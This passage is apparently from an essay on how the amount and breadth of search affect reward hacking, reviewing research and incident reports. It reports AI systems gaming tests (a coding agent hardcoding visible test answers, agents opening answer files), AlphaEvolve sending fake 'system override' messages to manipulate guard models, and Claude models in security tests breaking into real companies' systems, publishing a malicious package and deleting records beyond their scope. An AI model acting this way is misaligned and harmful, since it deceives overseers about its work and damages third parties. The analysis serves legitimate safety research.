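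Searching more makes an incomplete list of blocked options less effective. Suppose a task has 100 harmful shortcuts, each of which turns up in one attempt in 10,000, and all of them score higher than honest work. Blocking 99 of them reduces the risk from a single attempt from about 1% to 0.01%. Over 10,000 attempts, it reduces the risk only from near certainty to 63%. The risk is higher still if blocking the other 99 makes the agent more likely to try the remaining one.

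A commenter on the Arbital entry objects that sensible developers would never build a system to maximize a stated goal and then patch it with penalties, because that design is obviously hopeless. The reply is that advanced systems are likely to end up maximizing something over a large set of options, whatever their designers call it. Gui's coding models give this reply some support, because they kept looking in new places for a leaked repair although nobody had given them an explicit formula to maximize.

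Arbital concludes that a system should choose from approved strategies rather than from everything that nobody has forbidden. This barely limits the assistant that makes single payments, which needs only a list of payees and a maximum amount. A coding agent can also do most of its work with a fixed set of commands inside a container. The rule would limit the research agent much more, because the company wants it to find new ways to save money, and an approved list can contain only methods that people already know.

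## Experiments that vary the amount of search

In theory, the real quality of a best-of-n winner can rise, fall or do both as n grows, so only experiments can establish what happens in practice. A good experiment keeps the model and the task fixed, changes the amount of search, and judges the result by a standard that the search could not use. Experiments on best-of-n come closest, because the experimenter sets n directly. Researchers studying agents have varied the number of steps, the search method and the length of the model's reasoning, but none of these is an exact measure of the amount of search.

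### Best-of-n with a flawed scorer

The rise-and-fall curve comes from Gao and colleagues. Human ratings of so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" scorer instead. They trained smaller scorers on its judgements, picked whichever of n answers a small scorer rated highest, and checked how the gold scorer rated that answer. As n grew, the gold rating first rose and then fell.

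For best-of-n, a short formula fitted the curve well:

gain in gold rating = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly further search lowers it. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that value of d, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if quality peaked at 19 candidates, the one chosen from about 8,100 would be no better than a single attempt. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed its predictions with searches of up to 60,000.

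A larger model for writing the answers gained less from the search, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's. Larger scorers, and scorers with more training data, did better. In this experiment, the point at which more search became harmful depended mainly on the scorer, so a limit on n that ignored the scorer would be too strict for some systems and too loose for others.

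Aouad and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a much larger gold scorer and up to 8,192 candidates. They trained the small scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between answers. The highest real quality at any n grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so more data raised the peak but with steeply diminishing returns. In both experiments another model judged "real quality", so it is uncertain whether people would have seen the same peak.

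Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They drew n answers per question, up to 512, from a small Llama model and compared an ordinary scorer with one that used "caution", their name for lowering the scores of atypical answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Test | Ordinary scorer | Scorer with caution | Caution alone |
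|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Yu and colleagues report that accuracy on GSM8K improves steadily with n when caution is applied. Their figures show a small drop at the end, though much smaller than the drop with the ordinary scorer.

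The most surprising results are in the last column, "Caution alone", which ignores the scorer's quality ratings and picks the most typical answer, yet beat the ordinary scorer on all three tests. On BigBench-Hard, the ordinary scorer was so misleading that a search of 512 candidates returned a correct answer less than 2% of the time. The network that measures typicality was trained only on GSM8K questions, so its success on the other tests is encouraging.

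Out of 1,000 answers to a question about laundry, the ordinary scorer ranked first a long, detailed answer that was wrong and ignored the required format. Caution moved it down to 996th. On another question, caution raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a preference for the expected format, which would help less on tasks where good answers come in many forms.

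### Coding agents and hidden tests

When a coding agent searches, the score is usually the number of tests its program passes. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how poorly that score can reflect whether the program works. Their 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel, with one of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests to run while it works, while a second set of tests stays hidden from it.

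The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping the rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test might require all three in one query. The specification requires the software to handle such combinations, and a reference solution passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one. An agent that passes every visible test and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 points.

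Each run pairs a coding agent with a search method. At each step, the agent works on one version of the program, usually for up to ten minutes, and the search method decides which version it works on next. The study compares three methods:

- Linear improves a single version over and over and returns the last one.
- Autoresearch, Karpathy's design, also follows a single line of changes but keeps the version with the best visible score.
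- AIDE grows a tree of versions. It picks the most promising one so far and has the agent debug it, improve it or start a new draft.

More steps did not close the gap, which suggests that it did not come only from unfinished work. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search for every agent. For Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, it started fairly small and rose in the later steps. The worst tenth of runs kept very large gaps, which often grew as the search went on. Among the search methods, the typical gap rose late in the search under AIDE and Linear and stayed flatter under Autoresearch.

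These steps are a rough measure of search. The agent has a terminal and can write and test several versions within a single step, so the number of steps understates the number of attempts.

No search method was consistently safer. With Claude Code, all three had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. With Codex, AIDE achieved the best hidden score and Autoresearch had the largest gap. With OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran several different models, AIDE had the largest gap. Linear never selects a version by its score, so if selection by the search method caused most of the gap, Linear should have had a clearly smaller one with Claude Code. It did not, so much of the gap probably comes from how the agent writes code when it can see the tests.

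Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, so they had a commercial interest in the comparison. However, the results do not especially favour AIDE, and the study's most embarrassing example comes from an AIDE run.

Larger programs had larger gaps. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, the 90th-percentile gap (the gap that only one run in ten exceeds) grew by about 27 points. The worst gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

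Program length is not a measure of search either. The group of tasks with the shortest programs averaged 53 visible tests for about 5,000 lines of code, and the group with the longest averaged 54 for about 46,000, so the number of visible tests per thousand lines fell from about ten to about one. The larger gaps may reflect thinner testing, which a limit on search would not fix.

Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps between their pass rates on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, but the weaker ones passed far fewer hidden tests. This counts against a rule that tightens oversight as capability rises, since on this measure the weaker models need closer checking. However, Claude Code had large gaps even with Opus 4.6, which was one of the strongest models in the study, though newer models have since replaced it.

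### Gaming or incompetence

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. An honest but mediocre programmer would produce a gap too, because the hidden tests are harder. Suppose each feature of a program works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The program would pass 90% of tests that use one feature but only 73% of tests that need three, a gap of 17 points without any gaming.

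Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. A more common failure was code that handled each feature separately, so the features could not work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. They do not regard this failure as deliberate. The larger gaps of weaker models also seem to reflect a lack of skill more than an ability to cheat.

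Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler from outside the benchmark, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, a case its developers' own test suite had never covered. Zhao and colleagues count this 14.5-point gap as reward hacking too, but an unintentional omission would produce the same gap.

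Adding visible tests that combined features helped to distinguish between the explanations. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to do the work but had received no signal to do it. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely moved on several others, which suggests that those combinations were too hard for the agent.

The clearest case of gaming came from the same C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognized each test program and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE discarded it for the table, which scored higher on the visible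 tests. An overseer who had stopped the search earlier would have received a compiler that partly worked, so the further search made the result worse.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends reporting how much the gap has grown since the start, because a gap that was there from the beginning is a fault in the measure and not an effect of optimization. It treats a step at which the proxy score rises while real performance falls as the clearest sign of too much optimization. The lookup table meets this test, since the visible score rose by 44 points and the hidden score fell by 43. Most of the average gap in SpecBench does not clearly meet it. The late rise for Codex and Claude Code is therefore better evidence about search than the size of their gaps.

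### Longer runs and hidden selection

An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix to SpecBench, measured the effect of longer runs more directly. Agents had 100 steps to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score was the program's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole AI model that used it. Zhao and colleagues compared the share of tasks where the visible score improved with the share where the hidden score improved. The difference grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

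This is the largest effect of search length in any of these agent experiments, but the measure exaggerates it. A task can count as hacked only after the agent has improved the visible score, which happens on more tasks as the run goes on. A program that is faster on its own but makes no difference to the whole also counts as hacked, even if the agent optimized it honestly.

The team also had agents review their own work for signs of hacking. Reviewing after every improvement in the visible score lowered the hacking rate on the graphics tasks from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of contest programming problems. Self-review is therefore a poor substitute for tests that the agent cannot see.

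Selecting on hidden scores had a more promising effect. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched over the code of a research agent, a simplified AIDE. Over eight days, their system proposed 99 rewrites. It ran each working version on a set of tasks and kept a rewrite only if it improved the average score on data that the rewritten agent never saw. It kept seven. On graphics-chip tasks, which played no part in the selection, the hacking rate fell from 55% to 32%. A version that people had developed over two years had a rate of 39%.

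Every version of the agent had the same budget per task, so longer searches by the agent do not explain the improvement. The extra search was the system's selection among versions, and it coincided with less hacking. A rule that treated all search alike would tighten oversight of such a system even as its results became more trustworthy. However, the result comes from a single run, and a much longer search could start to exploit flaws in the hidden scores as well.

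### Shortcuts that agents find by exploring

Hidden tests cannot show whether an agent knew that it was cheating. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in text games so that a program could record when an agent used one. In Wordle, for example, the agent has to guess a secret five-letter word, but it also has access to a set of files, one of which contains the answer. Opening that file counts as a hack.

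To see how hacking develops, Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of the earlier games. Each model did this 20 times. Two of the five models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never hacked. The other three often played several games before they found the answer file. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again in later games.

The repetition affects estimates of risk. If each game carried an independent 5% chance of a hack, a run of ten games would contain 0.5 hacks on average. A model that finds the shortcut in the third game and uses it in every later one hacks eight games. These games are not independent, so the n × p limit does not apply. An overseer would therefore do better to stop the run or clear the memory after the first hack than to cap the total number of games.

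In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues varied how hard the shortcut was to find, from telling the model where the file was to encrypting it and burying it among other folders. Qwen and Kimi opened the file every time they knew its location and never when they had to look for it. The other models hacked less as the file became harder to find. This supports measuring search breadth, since an agent's behaviour depends on what it can easily reach as well as on how many attempts it makes.

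Making the game itself harder had the opposite effect. Most models hacked more when they had fewer guesses in Wordle or more disks to move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Similarly, Gui's coding models looked for leaked repairs mostly on the hardest bugs. Hard tasks also take longer searches, so records of ordinary use could show hacking rising with search even if search did not cause the increase.

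It is debatable whether opening the file is always cheating. The instructions mentioned the files and did not forbid reading them, so an agent might look out of something like curiosity. But some models wrote in their reasoning that they had found an exploit and would use it. Explicit instructions not to hack reduced the rate of hacking but did not eliminate it. The experimenters had planted these shortcuts, but in incidents outside the laboratory, agents have found openings that nobody planted.

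### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning towards a single answer is active search only if the model compares alternatives along the way, but a rule based on inference compute would count it either way. The evidence on whether longer reasoning increases hacking is mixed.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained three small models, from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, on data in which between 0% and 100% of the examples showed reward hacking. They then built a monitor to detect hacking from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. The monitor estimates how closely these activations resemble those of a model trained only on examples of reward hacking.

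Step-by-step reasoning raised this estimate in the Llama and Falcon models trained on data with 5% or 10% hacking examples. In Qwen the effect was weaker or reversed. The effect was small in models trained with 50% or 90% hacking examples, whose estimates were already high, and absent in models trained with none. Longer reasoning may amplify a tendency that training created, but there is no evidence here that it creates one.

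Wilhelm and colleagues call the evidence correlational. The monitor also read the reasoning when there was some and the answer when there was none, so part of the difference could come from comparing two kinds of text, although the absence of an effect in the clean models makes this less likely. A higher internal signal does not mean that there is more cheating in the final answer.

In a behavioural test, extra reasoning did not make a model's exploit worse, but it did not remove it either. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, had models play a simple game in which a boat should complete laps of a course. Arrows along the course give points, and GPT-5-mini found that it could collect points by stepping on and off the same arrow. The researchers scored progress around the course separately, without showing the model that score. GPT-5-mini scored 12.7 for progress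 at medium reasoning effort and 21.2 at high effort, while a Qwen model that completed the laps scored 48.4.

Nobody had told the models what the game was about, so confusion may explain some of these results. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Extra room to reason left that model's score almost unchanged.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence against the idea that more computation makes a system pursue a wrong goal more consistently. The researchers asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split the models' errors into bias and variance. If a model picks the same wrong option every time, its error is all bias, as one would expect from a system with a wrong goal. If its wrong answers are scattered, much of the error is variance. The researchers call the share of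 error due to variance "error-incoherence".

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety became less consistent as reasoning grew longer. This was partly because harder questions take more reasoning. But even on the same question, a model's longer attempts were less consistent than its shorter ones, though about as accurate. They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

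These results do not quite show what more search would do, because the models determined how long they reasoned, and a long attempt may be one in which the model got stuck. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, errors became slightly more consistent in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging answers also reduced the scatter, in proportion to the number of answers averaged.

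The tasks also gave the models little to game, and Hägele and colleagues say they see no meaningful misspecification in them. They worry that if a training objective were badly specified, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. Their findings are therefore compatible with those of Roth and colleagues, whose models had an obvious shortcut and used it repeatedly.

Search can turn a model's random errors into systematic ones. If the scorer ranks answers with a rare fault above the rest, a large best-of-n search will return one of them almost every time. Averaging the same answers would use the same amount of computation but almost eliminate the fault's influence.

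### The results side by side

| Experiment | What changed | What the researchers measured | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Best-of-n, up to 60,000 candidates | Rating by a gold scorer | Rose, then fell |
| Aouad and colleagues | Training data for the scorer | Best real quality at any n up to 8,192 | Rose slowly with more data |
| Yu and colleagues | Best-of-n, up to 512 candidates, with and without caution | Correct answers | Rose, then fell; the fall was smaller with caution |
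| Zhao and colleagues, SpecBench | Search steps | Gap between visible and hidden tests | Never closed; often grew late in the search |
| SpecBench | Search method | The same gap | No consistent winner |
| SpecBench | Program length | 90th-percentile gap | Up about 27 points per tenfold increase, with wide scatter |
| Zhao and colleagues, earlier study | Steps, from 10 to 100 | Tasks with visible improvement minus tasks with real improvement | Up from 26.4 to 57.8 points |
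| Srikanth and colleagues | Rewrites of an agent, selected on hidden scores | Hacking rate on other tasks | Down from 55% to 32% |
| Roth and colleagues | Successive games with a shared memory | Use of a planted shortcut | Often began after several games, then recurred; two of five models never hacked |
| Wilhelm and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning | Internal signs of hacking | Up in two model families after slight exposure to hacking; weaker or down in a third |
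| Çağatan and Zhao | Reasoning effort, medium to high | Hidden score in a boat game | Somewhat better |
| Hägele and colleagues | Naturally longer reasoning | Share of error that is inconsistent | Up |
| Hägele and colleagues | Larger reasoning budgets | The same share | Slightly down, except in one model |

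## Cases where a broad search found a strategy nobody intended

Roth and colleagues planted the shortcuts in their games, but developers often don't know a shortcut exists until a search finds it. This was a familiar problem in evolutionary search long before language models. An evolutionary search makes altered copies of a program or design, scores them, and makes further copies of the ones that score best.

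### Falling creatures and empty lists

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of digital evolution surprising researchers, told by the researchers involved. In one from 1994, Karl Sims searched over simulated creatures, varying both their bodies of connected blocks and the small neural networks that moved their joints. He scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further. Falling gave them a high average speed because the trial was short. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

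GenProg, a tool for repairing software, searches over altered versions of a faulty program and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. In one evaluation, the faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg returned a version that always output an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate full marks, so the scores could no longer rank them. This violates the assumption in the best-of-n calculations that candidates cannot affect each other's scores.

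In 1997, Robert Feldt used a search to find software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. A simulator gave higher scores to programs that put less stress on the aircraft and its pilot. Some programs applied a force so large that the simulator's number format overflowed and recorded the force as zero, which earned a perfect score. Feldt had expected to wait many generations for a good controller, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. A cap on the amount of search would hardly have helped, because the loophole was easier to find than a working controller. Lehman and colleagues think loopholes are often easier to find than the intended solution.

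A broad search can also find an unexpected strategy that is legitimate. One team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so it searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The search found a gait even for the combination in which no foot ever touched the ground, which the team had assumed was impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The team had made the search broad on purpose, and the unexpected gait did no harm.

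These cases don't show how often evolutionary searches go wrong, because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published what they call a "greatest hits" collection.

### Lenient checkers in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, runs an evolutionary search over computer programs. A language model writes altered copies of earlier programs, and a checker, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores each one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the system on 67 mathematical problems. Most of them involve finding an object with some extreme property, such as the largest set of points that avoids a certain pattern. Each program usually ran a search of its own, with perhaps 100 seconds to find the best object it could. One call to the language model could therefore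 start a search through millions of objects.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems and equalled it for 36.

The same searches also exploited weaknesses in the checkers. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon". For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the checker tests it at only a limited number of points, a function that is positive at those points and negative between them can pass.

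Other weaknesses come from rounding. One problem asks whether there is a convex polygon in which every corner has at least four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computers compare distances only approximately, so four corners very close together can pass as equidistant from a distant corner. Georgiev and colleagues therefore designed a score that penalized unequal distances more heavily when the polygon had a very short side. AlphaEvolve then found polygons with three equidistant corners for every corner, but never four. For a problem about infinitely long cylinders that all touch each other, they required every contact to lie inside a fixed cube, because AlphaEvolve could otherwise have used nearly parallel cylinders to exploit numerical errors. It still found a convincing arrangement of seven cylinders in two hours. In both cases, they made the checker stricter and did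 not need to reduce the search.

The checker was harder to fix when the score depended on a language model. In two side experiments, AlphaEvolve optimized programs that queried cheap models, and the replies affected the programs' scores. This gave the optimizer a way to game its own evaluation.

In the first case, a program earned money by identifying hidden mathematical functions. For a fee, it could put simple questions to a cheap model that knew the function and was instructed never to reveal it completely. AlphaEvolve eventually found programs that phrased the questions so that the model sometimes included the formula in its reply. The best programs were then the ones that extracted the formula fastest. Georgiev and colleagues restricted the replies to "yes" and "no", which worked better, although the model often gave wrong answers.

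The second experiment was a logic puzzle. Three guards, each played by a cheap model, stood in front of three doors that hid $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third told the truth only about the prize behind one particular door. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found questions that guarantee the $110 in theory, but its programs earned only $83 on average because the models could not reliably follow the convoluted wording. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then generated messages that announced a fictitious system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth, and the average rose to the full $110. Its working notes described this as an attack on "the framework of the simulation itself". The program with the perfect score was no longer solving the puzzle, because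 it made every guard tell the truth.

Search breadth mattered more than search amount here, because the programs could send a guard any English sentence, including a false override message.

### One model on two sets of tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

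METR suggests three possible reasons why o3 hacked more often on RE-Bench than on HCAST. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with a different program around the model. Only the first reason directly concerns search breadth, and this comparison doesn't isolate its effect from the other two. The gap does show that a hacking rate measured on one set of tasks may not hold on another. An overseer who knew only the HCAST rate would have underestimated the risk on RE-Bench by a factor of more than 40.

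### Four incidents in security tests

In all of the preceding cases, the damage stayed inside a test, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* adds that an OpenAI agent entered another organization's system during the same breach because that system held information related to the benchmark the agent was trying to solve. Running a model in a container without a network connection therefore protects outside systems only if the model cannot break out of the container.

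Anthropic responded by reviewing its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in July, and a longer Anthropic assessment in September added a fourth. In these four incidents, Claude models gained access to real outside systems across seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

All the runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise or limit where a model could look for the flag.

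| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did outside it | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered a third party's machine and read one person's information | The token budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not get the flag from its target, and a real company had almost the same name | Entered the company's systems and took data; in at least one run, also deleted records | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model lost access |
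| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise named a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name in a public registry, then used credentials that one of the 15 systems installing it had leaked | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's system | The model stopped |

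In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompts had given the models a false picture of their surroundings. By September, it had concluded that the models had also discounted much evidence that the systems were real, and it no longer took their claims to be in a simulation as proof that they believed it.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result from the run separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated the result as real in its reasoning after only 1% of its actions. After the rest, it described the result as part of a simulation or did not address whether it was real. The reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access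 to the reasoning and about 50% without it.

Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

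Opus 4.7 made a different mistake: it recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In reruns, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced the share of reruns in which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The lack of an explicit prohibition seems to have mattered a great deal, at least for this model.

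However, a boundary may need repeating. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the exercise's scope immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. These reruns began midway through a run that had already gone wrong, so a boundary stated at the start might work better than these results suggest.

### The model that stopped

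The internal research model, which Anthropic expects to be about as capable as Mythos 5, eventually recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended its attack. In July, Anthropic called this encouraging and noted that it was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. In September, Anthropic reran the model from the same point, allowing up to ten further actions, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns. It might have stopped later in the others, but the original decision looks more like luck than a dependable safeguard.

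Another change to the reruns worked much better. Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. In reruns that started when the model discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. In reruns that started later, when it was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but the command did not work. Much of the searching in these two incidents was therefore for a way to finish an impossible task.

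### Replicating the incidents

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident in which the only way to get the flag was outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious file or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Unlike the original prompts, this scenario stated a boundary, so stating one does not guarantee that a model will respect it.

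The percentages are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary test, because an automated auditor ran the scenario and tried to provoke misconduct. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had also correctly stated that some or all of its surroundings were fake. Such a model might behave better with real people and systems, but the original incidents are a reason not to count on that. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute rates, although Anthropic is cautious about the comparison too, because the results depend on how the auditor works.

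### What the cases prove

A single incident proves that a strategy was within a system's reach, but estimating how often it will happen again is much harder. Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The total includes every reviewed run in which a model could have obtained internet access, even if it never ran into a blocked task. Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise, in which the fictional company happened to share its name with a real one. The review also missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which came to light in August. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, covering much more than security tests, found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

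A rule based on autonomy level would not have picked out the six runs. The models in these tests worked without a person approving their actions, so the six were at the same autonomy level as the other 141,000. Autonomy is still relevant, because having someone approve each action might well have prevented the intrusions.

People also notice a broad search mainly when it goes wrong. Capture-the-flag exercises are open-ended by design, so a model that finds an unlisted route to the flag inside the exercise has done well, and nobody writes an incident report about it. AlphaEvolve is a useful case because Georgiev and colleagues reported on all 67 problems, including those where the system failed. Their results suggest that a broad search often produces valid discoveries and exploits under the same conditions, and that the checker determines which of them count.

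The security tests were also unusual. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that such tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. Even a rare strategy is therefore likely to turn up.

The incidents have at least three possible explanations: the missing boundaries, the length of the runs, and the models' tendency to keep going. These are hard to separate because all three were present together and the incidents were not controlled comparisons. Anthropic's reruns help assess the first. A separate incident also suggests that the false statement that there was no internet access doesn't explain everything. In August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the evaluators had deliberately given it access.

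Anthropic's timelines give some idea of what a cap on the number of actions would have done. Mythos 5 reached the real internet by its 30th action, had settled on its plan by about the 70th, and published the package at about the 1,400th. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target before it found the real company. The internal research model started breaking into outside systems after about 770 actions. A cap of 1,000 would have prevented the intrusions in the first two runs but not the third. A cap of 500 would have prevented all three, although Mythos 5 would already have spent hundreds of actions trying to open accounts with real services.

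Such a cap is easy to choose in hindsight, but an evaluator setting it beforehand would have had to weigh it against the hard exercises that a model can solve only with a large budget. The length of the runs determined how far the models got, but closing the connection would have limited what they could damage and prevented these intrusions without shortening any run.

Of the possible explanations, a model's disposition is the hardest to capture with a measure of search. In the replication, eight models faced the same scenario, and the share of runs with severe harm ranged from 12% to 82%. Greater capability did not explain the difference, since Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as the most capable of the models it compared, did far better than Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks it made a mistake in training Mythos 5 by leaving out some exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task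 was impossible. A version trained with more such exercises showed less of the biased reasoning that Anthropic had found in the incident.

In a further experiment, Anthropic changed a model's disposition by training a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating. It then put the model into a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, where the only way to get the flag was to attack an imitation of Hugging Face. The altered model carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models ever did, although every model had the same opportunity to find the necessary exploits, which Anthropic had deliberately made easy.

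## Self-directed pursuit as a measure of risk

Some Claude models did much more harm than others in Anthropic's replication. Self-directed pursuit, or how readily a system keeps going when something gets in its way, is a likelier explanation for this than the amount of search available to each model. An overseer might therefore want to measure pursuit and ignore search. Whether that would be wise depends partly on an older dispute among AI safety researchers over whether danger comes from strong optimization as such or from systems that have goals and act on them.

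### A model with no goals of its own

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) uses a story to argue that the danger comes from optimization. A developer has built a language model that seems safe by design. It has no wants and no memory between queries, and it can do the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought at a time. The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model's answer is to buy them online. When the developer asks for a better way, it outputs a program a few lines long.

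The program prompts the same model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips. For each idea, it prompts the model again for code to carry the idea out, then runs that code. The program is a crude agent, because it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. The model had no goal of becoming an agent. It had learned to give good answers, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer to the question.

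The developer in the story doesn't run the program. If someone did, it might crash or place a large number of orders. With a capable enough model, the response to one of the queries might point out that the ideas are badly coordinated and include an improved version of the program, which would then ask the model for further improvements. Eventually one branch of programs would shut down the others and organize the work. The model would be no smarter than at the start, and all the pursuit would happen in the programs around it.

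On this argument, removing the agent doesn't remove the danger. If the developer forbids the model to call itself, the model recommends calling another one. If the developer asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the model helps invent self-replicating machines, which someone could turn into a weapon. A good enough answer makes something dangerous available, and an agent is just a convenient tool for using it. In the comments, the post's author calls agency a way of using power rather than a source of it, so being an agent doesn't make a dog dangerous.

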